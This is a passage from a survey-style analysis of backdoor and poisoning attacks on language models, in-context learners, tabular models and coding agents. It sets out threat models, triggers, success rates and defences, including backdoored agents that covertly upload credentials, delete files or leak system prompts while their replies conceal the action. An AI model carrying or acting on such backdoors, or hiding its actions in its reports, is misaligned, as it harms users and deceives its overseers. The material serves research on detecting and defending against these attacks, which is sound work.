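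The website owner has the least access and controls neither the model nor the training set. This attacker hides instructions in a page or in a tool's output, and a stronger "teacher" agent follows them while it collects traces. A new agent trained on those traces learns to follow the instructions too. Since the hidden instructions also serve as the trigger, some of the effect is ordinary prompt injection, in which a model obeys commands planted in the material it reads. Before the poisoned training, the same instructions worked 17% of the time in customer service and 41% on the web, so the training added about 83 and 51 percentage points.

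Users are worse off when a backdoor comes from poisoned data or websites than when a malicious redistributor adds it, because the model comes from its real developer, with a valid signature if there is one, and they have no cleaner original to go back to. The model also seems to work well. In customer service, the agent trained on traces from the poisoned environment completed 43.8% of its tasks, compared with 22.6% for the base model, so a developer who looked only at performance would prefer the backdoored one.

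### Behaviour that waits for the user

A user's own changes to a model can also activate hidden behaviour. The paper *Mind the Gap* describes models that appear harmless at full precision but behave maliciously once someone converts them to GGUF. A test of the original download would not cover the converted model that the user runs.

*Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the user's own fine-tuning activates the backdoor. The attacker wants the altered model to behave normally before fine-tuning and to misbehave after most kinds of fine-tuning that users are likely to do. Because the attacker doesn't know the user's data or training settings, the researchers simulated a short round of fine-tuning on a general dataset while preparing the model. They also trained the misbehaviour to appear after small random changes to the weights.

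In one test, the attacker wanted the model to mention a fast-food brand in its answers, and in another, to comply with harmful requests. The researchers then acted as the user and fine-tuned each model for 2,000 steps on one of four public datasets. They compared the results with those of a model without the attack.

| User's fine-tuning data | Answers naming the brand (Phi-2) | Harmful compliance (Llama-3.2-3B) |
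|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% (0.0%) | 3.1% (4.4%) |
| General instructions | 0.6% (0.0%) | 55.5% (11.0%) |
| Programming | 47.2% (0.0%) | 89.9% (42.7%) |
| Mathematics | 65.3% (0.0%) | 94.7% (24.2%) |
| Medical questions | 43.8% (0.0%) | 92.1% (22.5%) |

The brand attack failed on general instructions, which the researchers say directly counteract it. For harmful requests, the figures in brackets show that benign fine-tuning by itself weakens a model's safety training, so the attack accounts for only part of the rise.

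Neither behaviour would show up in a test before fine-tuning, though the attack did leave other signs. The altered Llama model scored 42.7% on a programming benchmark where the ordinary one scored 56.7%. That gap would give users reason to investigate, but they would see it only if they tested both models.

These attacks need no trigger in the input, although Gloaguen and colleagues also made a version in which the brand appears only when the prompt contains a keyword. In that version, the fine-tuned model has an ordinary backdoor that was inactive in the file the user downloaded. People who use only in-context learning never change the weights, so they don't activate the backdoor themselves, but they could receive an active copy from someone who fine-tuned the model in good faith and shared it.

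## Attackers who control the examples instead of the weights

In context poisoning, the attacker leaves the weights alone and plants the link between trigger and output in the demonstrations. With $\theta$ for the original weights and $C'$ for the poisoned demonstrations, the attacker wants

$$F_{\theta}(t(x);\, C') = y_t \quad \text{and} \quad F_{\theta}(x;\, C') = y$$

so that a triggered query gets the attacker's output $y_t$ and an ordinary query gets the correct output $y$. A weight backdoor has the same two aims, but with altered weights $\hat\theta$ and whatever demonstrations $C$ the user happens to choose.

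### Compared with a weight backdoor

| | Weight backdoor | Context poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The weights or some of the training data | The demonstrations, or the source they come from |
| Who supplies the poisoned part | A model publisher, a redistributor or a source of training data | A prompt-writing service, the author of a shared template, or anyone who can write to the source |
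| How long it lasts | Until someone changes or replaces the weights | As long as the poisoned examples stay in the context |
| Must the attacker know the task? | Yes for a task-specific backdoor, no for a task-agnostic one | Yes, but the demonstrations usually reveal it |

*BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang et al., 2024) describes two attackers of this kind. One runs a malicious prompt-writing service, and the other intercepts prompts by compromising a chatbot or a tool that formats its input. Both could attack a commercial model they can reach only through an API.

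An attacker who can edit the user's query as well as the examples has little reason to poison the examples, since they could simply add an instruction or change the question. The attack makes more sense for someone who contributes examples and later submits an input. For example, a spammer might report a few messages that a filter then uses as demonstrations, and later send a message containing the trigger.

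A poisoned example may last for one request, or for months if it is in a shared template or a table that the model reads for every request. MITRE D3FEND, a public catalogue of attack techniques, uses the similar term *AI Agent Context Poisoning* for any manipulation of an agent's context, such as adding instructions to its memory, with or without a trigger.

The context poisoner has to know the task, because the poisoned examples must be examples of it. But anyone who can edit the demonstrations can usually read them too, and they show the task, the layout and the label words. So this attacker, unlike Kandpal and colleagues' attacker, doesn't have to guess the prompt. However, the attack affects only people who use those examples, while an altered model can affect everyone who downloads it.

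### Is it a backdoor?

The argument for calling this attack a backdoor is that it behaves like one. Xiang and colleagues give their attacker the same two goals as an attacker who plants a backdoor in the weights. If the context stays fixed, a person who sends queries can't tell whether the backdoor is in the examples or the weights. Researchers also measure both kinds of attack by attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy.

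The case against calling an attack through the examples a backdoor is that the model never changes. Vassilev and colleagues classify backdoor poisoning as a kind of poisoning, which by their definition requires training. The same model is clean again with a fresh context, so there would be nothing in its weights to find or repair.

Researchers often use training-time terms for these attacks anyway. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, lists them under poisoning but notes that they don't modify the weights. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* argues that the context takes the place of the training data, so it classifies its attack using Vassilev and colleagues' categories.

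It seems most accurate to say that the backdoor is in the application rather than the model. Specifying this helps the person responsible know where to look.

Neither argument supports calling an attack a backdoor if it has no trigger. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (2024) describes an attack that changes the wording of demonstrations to make the model less accurate in general. The survey reports that the attack lowered accuracy by up to 10% in experiments on models including GPT-4.

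### ICLAttack and correctly labelled poison

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad safety assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tested demonstrations that contained a trigger and carried the attacker's label. Anyone who checked the labels could notice that some were wrong. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* with ICLAttack, which uses only correct labels.

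Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify film reviews as negative whenever the trigger is present. In the first version of ICLAttack, the attacker adds the trigger to some of the demonstrations that are already negative. In the second, the trigger is a particular prompt layout, which the attacker uses for some negative demonstrations and later for the query. The user's text then needs no trigger, but the attacker must control how the application formats queries. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker can access the whole deployment, while users only send queries.

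The tested models had 1.3 to 180 billion parameters. On film reviews, the first version of the attack had a success rate between 85.2% and 99.8% on five models from the open OPT family, and 86.6% on the largest model, Falcon-180B. Average clean accuracy on the OPT models barely changed, from 91.3% to 91.7%.

The results on a second task, detecting offensive posts, are much less informative, although the ASR was 100% on all five OPT models. The published percentages fit a test set of 858 posts, 239 of them outside the target class. A model that always answered with the target class would then be right 72.14% of the time, which is the clean accuracy of the smallest OPT model before the attack. The other four scored between 72.84% and 76.69%. Models this close to always answering with the target class would have a high ASR without any poison.

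The attack's success also depended on where the trigger was. On the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, the ASR was 99.8% with the trigger at the end of the demonstrations and the query, 36.2% at the beginning and 19.8% at random positions. An attacker who can't choose where the trigger appears in the query therefore succeeds much less often than the main results suggest.

Later tests also cast doubt on whether ICLAttack is "universal", as its paper's title claims. In *ICLShield*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) reran the attack on film reviews. They got the same ASR as Zhao and colleagues on the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, but only 71.7% on GPT-J (down from 98.4%) and 33.7% on the larger GPT-Neo (down from 97.9%). The gap may be due to the choice of demonstrations, which Zhao and colleagues list as a limitation. On GPT-4o, the ASR was only 7.2% for film reviews and 11.8% for news topics.

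More capable models don't resist every kind of context poisoning, however. Xiang and colleagues poisoned demonstrations that include worked reasoning, adding a step that changes the answer, such as multiplying it by a fixed number. Averaged over six reasoning tasks, the ASR was 97.0% on GPT-4, 85.1% on GPT-3.5 and 76.6% on Llama 2. The earlier attack from *DecodingTrust*, which has no such step, never exceeded 18.3%.

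These rates count the responses that contain the attacker's step, whether or not they reach the attacker's answer. When Ren and colleagues repeated the attack on school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 included the step 86.3% of the time but reached the intended wrong answer only 8.3% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached that answer 69.1% of the time. A model that reasons better is more useful to this attacker partly because it does the attacker's arithmetic correctly.

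### Two concepts from the same demonstrations

Ren and colleagues propose an explanation for these attacks. Their hypothesis is that a model given poisoned demonstrations infers two concepts at once, a task concept $z_1$ ("judge the review") and an attack concept $z_2$ ("answer negative when the trigger appears"). Its output is then a mixture of the two:

$$P(y \mid C', x) = P(y \mid x, z_1)\,P(z_1 \mid C', x) + P(y \mid x, z_2)\,P(z_2 \mid C', x)$$

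They assume that on a triggered query the task concept always gives the correct answer and the attack concept always gives the attacker's. The probability that the attack succeeds then depends only on how strongly the model favours one concept over the other. From this they derive the bound

$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) \le \frac{1}{R + 1}, \qquad R = \frac{P(z_1 \mid C')}{P(z_2 \mid C')}$$

If the demonstrations support the two concepts equally, $R = 1$ and the bound is 50%. If they favour the task nine to one, the bound is 10%.

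The proof requires the probabilities of the two concepts, given the demonstrations and the query, to be independent. But if these are the only two concepts, their probabilities add up to one, so one falls whenever the other rises. The bound also leaves out the query, although the query's trigger is presumably strong evidence for the attack concept. It is safer to treat the formula as a guide to what should help than as a guarantee.

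For $m$ poisoned and $n$ clean demonstrations, Ren and colleagues break the ratio down further:

$$R \propto \frac{P(z_1)}{P(z_2)} \cdot \left(\frac{P(y_t \mid t(x), z_1)}{P(y_t \mid t(x), z_2)}\right)^{m} \cdot \left(\frac{P(y \mid x, z_1)}{P(y \mid x, z_2)}\right)^{n}$$

The first factor is how plausible each concept was before the model saw any examples. The second is the effect of the poison. One poisoned example divides $R$ by ten if the task concept would give its wrong label only 10% of the time and the attack concept would always give it.

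With correct labels, however, both concepts predict "negative" for a negative review that contains the trigger, so the second factor is close to one and more poison hardly changes $R$. This would explain why ICLAttack has so little effect on GPT-4o, which classifies film reviews almost perfectly. It does not easily explain the ASR near 100% on OPT models that also classify them well. Those models may be following something simpler than either concept, such as the label that went with similar wording in the demonstrations.

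The third factor is the only one a defender can easily change. The defence, also called ICLShield, adds clean demonstrations to the suspect ones. It chooses half of the clean ones for their similarity to the suspect demonstrations, which may contain the trigger, and half because the model already labels them correctly with high confidence. The table shows some of the results against ICLAttack.

| Task and model | ASR, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
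|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-J | 71.7% → 19.6% | 89.8% → 83.1% |
| Film reviews, Llama 3 (8B) | 47.6% → 17.2% | 94.7% → 94.4% |
| Film reviews, OPT (66B) | 100% → 76.4% | 87.6% → 68.6% |
| Film reviews, GPT-4o | 7.2% → 3.9% | 98.4% → 98.3% |
| News topics, GPT-Neo (2.7B) | 97.0% → 9.3% | 69.3% → 53.8% |
| News topics, GPT-4o | 11.8% → 2.3% | 89.5% → 88.9% |

ICLShield lowered the attack success rate by an average of 29 percentage points across the main tests on open models. Two older methods, which try to remove the trigger from the text, each lowered it by about 3 points. But ICLShield sometimes made models much worse at the task itself. The largest OPT model lost 19 points of clean accuracy and still followed the trigger three times in four.

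The choice of clean examples seems to matter. Zhao and colleagues had tried another defence that adds clean examples, but it left the attack success rate at 99.2% on the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model. ICLShield lowered the rate on the same model from 99.8% to 30.4%.

The ICLShield defence needs a pool of labelled examples that the user trusts. A user who has such a pool could often replace the suspect demonstrations with trusted ones, which removes the poison. ICLShield is more useful to someone who can't remove the existing examples, such as a developer working with a fixed template.

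### Poisoned rows in a table

Tabular models take far more demonstrations than language models usually do, so a poisoned one is harder to spot by eye. In the intrusion-detection tests of *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, the attacker wants malicious traffic to pass as benign. The table compares attackers with different powers over the 2,000 context rows, on one of two datasets.

| Change to the context | Share | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL |
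|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and wrong label on the same rows | 0.5% (10 rows) | ASR 95.9% | ASR 99.7% |
| Wrong labels, no trigger | 20% | Accuracy 98.9% | Accuracy 88.2% |
| Choice of genuine, correctly labelled rows | 20% | Accuracy 99.6% | Accuracy 99.7% |

With 40 or more triggered rows, the attack success rate was 100% on both models. Even with 400, clean accuracy stayed above 99.8%, so a test on ordinary traffic would not have revealed the attack.

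The main trigger was deliberately extreme, setting the chosen columns to ten standard deviations above the mean. A simple range check on each column would probably catch it, and real network traffic may not be able to take such values. The near-perfect ASR therefore shows how readily the models learn a conspicuous association from a few rows, but it is weaker evidence of what an attacker could do with plausible traffic.

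The attacker in the last row of the table can only choose which genuine data rows enter the context. The researchers had this attacker favour rows close to the opposite class, expecting them to blur the boundary. The choice caused no systematic harm, even on the tenth of test rows that were hardest to classify. They caution that they tried only one way of choosing rows, on datasets where every model was almost always right.

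Two other studies suggest that a subtler choice of context could also do damage. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) flipped the labels of the rows closest on average to all the others. This hurt two tabular models substantially more than it hurt an ordinary neural network retrained on the same rows, so the attacker's choice of rows matters, at least when the labels are wrong. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) found that even correct examples can make language models perform worse. On film reviews, replacing the original demonstrations with altered ones that still fit the task consistently lowered accuracy, sometimes below the model's accuracy with no examples. However, those demonstrations were reworded, unlike the rows in the intrusion study, which were left unchanged.

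### Poisoning aimed at one row

*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* describes an attacker who needs no trigger. The attacker knows which row the model will be asked about and places an exact copy of it in the context with the wrong label. For example, a loan applicant who could edit a lender's records might add a copy of their own application marked "repaid". The attacker needs write access to the records but no access to the model.

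The study covered 30 public datasets, with at most 2,400 rows in the context. One poisoned row flipped 53% of TabICL's previously correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's, and three flipped almost all of them. Copies with the true label flipped almost none, so the wrong label caused the flips. Performance on other rows hardly changed.

TabPFN makes its predictions by a weighted vote. It gives each context row $j$ a weight $a_j$, with the weights adding up to one, and the probability of the wrong label is

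$$\pi_W = \sum_{j \in W} a_j$$

where $W$ is the set of rows that carry that label. The prediction flips when $\pi_W$ passes one half. The poisoned row contributes its own weight and also draws more weight to genuine rows of the wrong class. In TabICL, the model's internal representation of the target row turns towards the average of the wrong class.

Unlike XGBoost in the intrusion study, the comparison models here were trained on the poisoned rows. The attack flipped the predictions of CatBoost, a conventional tree-based model, as often as those of the tabular foundation models. It almost always flipped a random forest's predictions and hardly ever a logistic regression's. The new risk with in-context models is that a poisoned row takes effect at prediction time, without a training run, and the attacker can delete it afterwards. An investigator would then find nothing wrong with the table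 or the model, unless the operator had recorded the context used for each prediction.

An exact copy of the query is easy to find by searching the context for duplicates. The study uses exact copies partly because they are so conspicuous, and it doesn't show how well a disguised copy would work.

### Altering only the query

Hu, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Only Prompt-Agnostic Attacks on Visual In-Context Learning*, study an attacker who controls neither the weights nor the demonstrations. The targets are Painter and three similar image models, which mark objects or text by colouring them in. The attacker can query the system with their own example pairs but doesn't know which pair the operator will use later. They try to change the query image slightly so that its objects fade into the background or separate objects merge into one colour.

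The attacker does not know the real example pair, so they need a stand-in while preparing the image. Hu and colleagues use the query image itself, paired with the system's own output for it. On SegGPT, one of the four models, 15.5% of the objects' area then survived under example pairs not used to prepare the image, compared with 91.8% when the stand-in was a randomly chosen pair.

Abad and colleagues' attacker on Painter also controlled only the query at the time of use, but had altered the weights in advance. Here the model and the demonstrations are both honest, and a small change $\delta$ to the image is enough to cause the error:

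$$F_{\theta}(x + \delta;\, C) \ne F_{\theta}(x;\, C)$$

That makes the attack evasion, the use of adversarial examples, and not a backdoor.

The attacks also differ in how many model evaluations they need. Someone with a backdoor can immediately add the same trigger to any image. Hu and colleagues' attacker has to search for a separate $\delta$ for each image, which takes 600 rounds of 65 model evaluations, or 39,000 in all. An operator could make that search difficult by limiting or monitoring queries, but this would do little against a trigger that works the first time.

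Evasion doesn't depend on in-context learning either. In the intrusion study, optimized changes to the query row also fooled XGBoost, which doesn't use in-context examples, up to 52 percentage points more often than random changes of the same size.

An investigator with clean copies of each part can tell the three attacks apart by swapping the parts one at a time. If the bad output disappears with the original weights and the same demonstrations, the cause is in the weights. If it persists after that swap but disappears with clean demonstrations, the cause is context poisoning. If it persists after both swaps, the attack is evasion. The investigator should swap the weights first, because changing the demonstrations can also hide a weight backdoor, as happened with the fine-tuned backdoor in the *BadEdit* comparison.

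One attack can belong to two categories when one model's output becomes another's training data. Hu and colleagues used an in-context model to label images and then trained an object detector on the labels. When 30% of the labels came from attacked images, the detector's score on a standard accuracy measure fell from 0.761 to 0.281. Altering the images was an evasion attack on the labelling model and a data poisoning attack on the detector.

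## When the task is carried out by an agent

An attacker who backdoors a chat model has to guess what people will write. With an agent, the harness (the software around the model) supplies most of the prompt, so the attacker has to guess what harness will be used instead. The harness provides a system prompt and a description of every tool, then adds the result of each action before prompting the model for the next one.

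Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, describe this as a loop. At step $k$ the model reads the context $c_k$ and returns an action $a_k$. The harness carries out the action, gets an observation $o_k$ (such as the contents of a file), and appends both:

$$a_k = f_{\theta}(c_k), \qquad c_{k+1} = c_k \oplus (a_k, o_k)$$

After an agent has taken twenty or thirty steps, the trigger could be anywhere in its context, much of which may be files and command output that neither the user nor the attacker has read.

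The tool descriptions matter for the same reason label words did in Kandpal and colleagues' prompts. The backdoor has to produce the attacker's action in whatever form the harness accepts, or the action will not run. For example, the coding agent Claude Code runs shell commands through a tool named Bash, while Codex, another coding agent, uses a tool with a different name and expects the command in two parts.

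An attacker who poisons the training data early also does not know what chat template the model will use or how later training will turn it from a model that only continues text into an agent.

### An action instead of an answer

An agent's tool call takes effect when the harness executes it, whereas a wrong label does harm only if someone relies on it. The call often runs with all of the user's permissions, and some effects are irreversible. Syros and colleagues tested three malicious actions: deleting the agent's working files, leaking the user's commands, and letting the attacker connect to the machine.

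Only the deletion stops the agent from finishing its job. With the other two, the attacker would prefer the agent to do the user's task well, because good work gives the user no reason to look further. This reverses one of the goals in *BadNets*, where the triggered output had to be wrong.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested how well a backdoored agent can hide a malicious action. They backdoored two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to upload the user's credentials. In 95% to 97% of the cases where the backdoor fired, the model made both the malicious call and the one the user needed. With the most predictable decoding setting, its replies never mentioned the upload. When the original model was given the same call and its result in the context, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of replies. An agent's account of its work is therefore poor evidence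 of what it did.

The attack success rate is also harder to define for an agent. Syros and colleagues count a success only if the call runs and has its intended effect. In one of their tests, the model made the call in 41.3% of triggered trials, but the attack worked in only 32.7%. Pallakonda and colleagues count every call the model makes, whether or not it would work, so the two papers' rates are not directly comparable.

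### Two attackers with different blind spots

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu and colleagues consider an attacker who can only add documents to a developer's training text. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), the attacker fine-tunes a finished model and publishes it.

| | Pretraining poisoning | *Kerkoporta* |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Up to 0.1% of the pretraining text | All the fine-tuning |
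| Knows | Nothing about the architecture, chat template, later training or harness | The weights, and the prompts and tools of public harnesses |
| Loses control when | The developer collects the text | The model is public |
| Cannot choose | How the developer trains or deploys the model | The victim, or the victim's harness |
| Tested on | Single requests for a shell command | Coding tasks of up to thirty turns |

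It is realistic to assume that the publisher knows about harnesses, even proprietary ones, because anyone who connects their own model to a harness can read every prompt and tool description it sends.

The outsider still makes one guess about deployment, that someone will build an agent that can run shell commands. Without such an agent, the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' study is useless, because it works by making the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server.

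### Poison that survives clean training

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent in three stages: imitation of good examples, training on people's preferences, and reinforcement learning on shell tasks.

They tested two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker must plant where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which can occur naturally on that company's machines. They let the agent try each test prompt 32 times and counted the prompt as a success if the agent produced the malicious command at least once. The table shows these results after all the clean training, with the average success rate of a single attempt in brackets.

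| Model size | Naturally occurring path | Planted rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% (0.7%) | 2.1% (0.1%) |
| 1.7B | 51.9% (10.9%) | 4.0% (0.4%) |
| 4B | 92.7% (50.9%) | 10.5% (1.8%) |

Counting the best of 32 attempts makes sense for this attacker, because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and one success could be enough. But repeated attempts at the same prompt help less than the single-attempt success rate suggests. In one of the 4B runs with the rare string, a single attempt succeeded 3.96% of the time. If each attempt independently had that chance, at least one of 32 would succeed on about 73% of prompts. The actual figure was 20.0%, so the backdoor must have worked fairly often on some prompts and hardly ever on the rest.

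The clean training did not remove the backdoor, and its first stage made it much stronger. For the 4B model with the natural trigger, success in 32 attempts rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after the first stage, then stayed close to that level. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the chat format. Training it to act as an agent also enabled it to act on the poison.

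Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning either. On general benchmarks, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. After the later training, the poisoned models never produced the command on a standard set of shell requests.

Success rose with model size under both triggers. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but results from three sizes up to 4B are weak evidence for that. Success also varied widely between training runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs of the 1.7B model with the natural trigger. This variation matters more to an outsider, who depends on the developer's run, than to a publisher, who can discard a run in which the backdoor turns out weak.

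The number of documents also mattered. None of five models ever produced the command with 250 documents, although that number had been enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor.

### Triggers that nobody has to plant

An attacker who uses a rare string as the trigger needs access at deployment, to get the string onto a web page or into a file that the agent will later read. A path containing the company's name is already on the victim's machine, and the victim's own request can bring it into the context, so the attacker's work is finished once the poisoned documents are in the corpus.

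The attacker doesn't need to know the exact paths either. After the first stage of clean training, the 4B model's success rate was 92.0% on paths absent from the poison and 92.2% on paths in it.

However, Hu and colleagues tested the two triggers on different kinds of request, so the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% does not measure the effect of the trigger alone. They tested the rare string on routine jobs such as checking logs, after removing any request to download or install something. The paths appeared in requests to set up machines, at least one of which asked for a remote setup script. Downloading and running a script is a much more natural response to a request like that than to a routine job.

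Models trained without poison never produced the attacker's command on these setup requests, so the poison was necessary. But Hu and colleagues do not report how often the poisoned models produced it on setup requests with another company's path. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the 92.7% depends on the name.

A natural trigger also gives the attacker less control, because the backdoor can activate at any time for anyone with a matching path, including a developer who is watching.

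Publishers can use natural triggers too. The backdoor in *SilentCall* activates when the date in the system prompt falls in a chosen year. It fired on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and at most 0.6% of others. No user has to type anything unusual, and a test that uses the current date will miss the backdoor until that year arrives. Pallakonda and colleagues tested only one trigger and one malicious action, in one family of models. A harness that leaves the date out of the system prompt would presumably never activate the backdoor.

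Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, use ordinary technical words from the victims' field as the trigger, but they assume the agent has tools to read stored user information and send web requests.

In *MetaBackdoor*, a long conversation history can itself be the trigger, because the input grows as the conversation goes on. In one version, the model tries to email the conversation to the attacker. In simulated conversations, it made the email call correctly 1% of the time below 500 tokens, 37% between 500 and 700, and 75% above 700, though the last figure comes from only 32 trials. The researchers counted a leak as correct if its first 30 tokens matched the conversation, so the test doesn't show that the model could copy out a long history in full.

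### One backdoor in several harnesses

*Kerkoporta* uses a planted trigger, a nonsense word in a file name or a file's contents, so someone has to get the word into the project the agent is working on. Syros and colleagues put it into five public code repositories that were not in the training data and gave the agent harmless tasks there, such as summarizing the project.

The researchers prepared the backdoor with Claude Code, then ran the same models, unchanged, in two other harnesses. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) over the five repositories.

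| Model | Claude Code | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 97.0% | 74.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.0% | 77.0% | 63.0% |

Pi's shell tool is much like Claude Code's, while Codex requires the two-part command. Syros and colleagues think this difference probably explains the larger drop. When the models made the malicious call, they nearly always reproduced it accurately, so changing the harness mainly affected whether the backdoor fired.

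The averages include some complete failures. In one repository, the smaller model's ASR was 100% in Claude Code and zero in the other two harnesses. In another, it was 100% in Claude Code, 95% in Pi and 6.7% in Codex. With only five repositories, one such failure moves the average by up to 20 points. The backdoor transfers to some harnesses it was not made for, but an attacker could not rely on it to work against a particular victim.

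Success on familiar tasks was also a poor predictor of success elsewhere. When Syros and colleagues halved the poison, to a quarter of the number of clean examples, the ASR was still 85.9% or higher on tasks like those in the training data, but between 32.7% and 63.4% in the new repositories. They warn against comparing this share with Hu and colleagues' 0.1%, because that figure represents about 100 million tokens, while their own poison consisted of 600 or 1,200 recorded coding sessions.

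### Aiming at one harness

The publisher may prefer a backdoor that does not transfer. In a second version, Syros and colleagues made it depend on a tool that Claude Code offers and Pi doesn't. With $U$ for the set of tools that the harness describes to the model and $u$ for the chosen tool, the aim is

$$f_{\hat\theta}(t(x)) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's call} & \text{if } u \in U \\ \text{the normal action} & \text{if } u \notin U \end{cases}$$

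This matches the earlier definition of a task-specific backdoor, except that a tool replaces the target task. When the tool was present in Claude Code, the attack success rate was 62.8% for the smaller model and 95.0% for the larger one. It was zero for both models without the tool, and also zero in Pi.

An attacker could use this to target users of one product while staying hidden from anyone who tests the model in another. However, the larger model also made the malicious call in 1% to 5% of trials without the trigger word. The test harness was also simpler than the real one, with only a small subset of Claude Code's roughly 40 tools.

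### Would the user notice a worse agent?

Planting the backdoor made both models worse at ordinary coding. Syros and colleagues then trained them a little further on clean tasks. The table gives average scores on two benchmarks, one covering terminal work and the other real software bugs.

| Model | Terminal tasks | Software bugs | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
| 4B, backdoored | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
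| 4B, after further training | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9B, original | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| 9B, backdoored | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| 9B, after further training | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

The backdoored 4B model ended up better than the original at terminal tasks and slightly worse at fixing bugs, so a user who compared the two might well choose it. The 9B model recovered much less. Much of its remaining deficit came from timeouts, which will count against it with users who have to wait for an agent. Without the timed-out runs, it scored 57.9% on software bugs, against 59.2% for the original.

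From these figures, the user can tell whether the published copy is worse than the original. The figures do not show that the backdoor itself leaves performance unharmed, because the original model had none of the further training, and a clean model with the same training might have scored even higher.

### Following a rule in a new context

All the backdoors above produce an action the attacker chose in advance. The backdoor in *MetaBackdoor*, however, leaks unseen system prompts, so its output has to change with each deployment. The poisoned examples contained only ten system prompts, so the model must have learned a rule, roughly "when the input is long enough, repeat your instructions", instead of memorizing a particular text.

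The model applied the 64-token threshold imprecisely. It leaked the prompt 15% of the time at 60 tokens and 55% at 63, and reached 100% only at 67. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to sort news articles, it still leaked the prompt about 40% of the time. Its accuracy on the news was 91.55%, almost the same as the 91.68% of a model that never had the backdoor.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, go further and let the attacker choose the instruction after training. In ordinary prompt injection, the attacker can only hope that the model obeys the planted command. Here the trigger marks the command as one to obey. If $s$ is the user's instruction and $s'$ the attacker's, the backdoored model should behave as follows:

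$$F_{\hat\theta}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{a response to } s' & \text{if the trigger surrounds } s' \\ \text{a response to } s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The experiments used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which were then trained to prioritise the user's instructions over any found in other text. The injected instructions were simple questions on varied subjects, and the backdoored models still answered between 90.0% and 99.4% of them after this training. Ordinary injection succeeded at most 32.5% of the time, and less than 1% of the time against the stronger of the two defences.

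The models followed some triggered instructions more reliably than others. When the system prompt told them to keep a password secret, they revealed it in 59% to 89% of cases. In a single example with a harmful request, the Llama model refused and the Qwen model complied. When Chen and colleagues cut the poisoned share from 2% to 0.1% for one model, the ASR fell to about 70%, and defensive training then lowered it to about 7%.

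Such a backdoor would be more useful to an attacker if ordinary injection stopped working. *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (2026) reports no successful attacks on GPT-5.4, without any added defence, in parts of two standard injection benchmarks. The paper suggests that these older tests no longer challenge strong models, so the result doesn't mean that injection has stopped working. Chen and colleagues also didn't test their backdoor on any model nearly as strong as GPT-5.4.

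### Does this amount to "any task"?

A fixed action can meet Abad and colleagues' definition of a task-agnostic backdoor even if it is unrelated to the task. An agent can upload the same credentials while it translates a letter, fixes a bug or books a flight, much as Painter could return the same green image for deraining and for depth estimation.

A fixed action may be all the attacker needs for theft or sabotage. Hu and colleagues' agent always runs the same command, but the attacker can rewrite the script on the server at any time, so the effect on the victim's machine can change long after training.

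Corrupting every task is a different goal. A bad translation has to be a translation, and a flaw hidden in a program has to suit that program. The output would have to satisfy

$$F_{\hat\theta}(t(x);\, C) = w(x, C)$$

where $w(x, C)$ is a plausible but wrong answer to whatever task the context $C$ specifies. None of the agent experiments above tested this. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned pretraining text could plant behaviour that adapts to its surroundings, and they give flaws tailored to each program as an example.

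*MetaBackdoor* shows that a backdoor's output can depend on the context, but its backdoor only copies part of that context. The triggered instructions in Chen and colleagues' study come closer, since the model can use its general abilities to carry out whatever the attacker writes. An attacker who knew the user's task could ask for a specific error, while one who didn't might just ask for wrong answers, as in the altered chat templates used with factual questions.

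However, that attacker would again need access to the input, and so would lose the main advantage of a natural trigger. Chen and colleagues also tested an attack that is easier to spot than a subtle error, in which backdoored models ignored the user's question and answered the attacker's. In the test without defences, under 1% of responses contained the answer to the original question, so anyone who read the reply would probably notice something was wrong.

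## What the user can check or repair

A threat model for a system that accepts any task should also state what the defender has and knows. The defender is usually the user, and a check that works for someone with the original weights may be useless to someone who can only send prompts. In their review of defence papers, Abad, Krček and colleagues assume that defenders at every level of access have clean test data, which they call a standard assumption in the literature. But a user whose model accepts any task can collect such data only for the tasks she has in mind.

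| What the user has | What it allows | Who may lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Retraining the model and inspecting its internal activity | Anyone who uses the model through an API |
| A clean reference model | Comparing two models on the same prompts | Anyone whose model was malicious from its first release |
| Clean data | Measuring ordinary performance and retraining | Anyone who doesn't yet know what tasks will come up |
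| The target task | Testing and retraining on that task alone | Nearly everyone |
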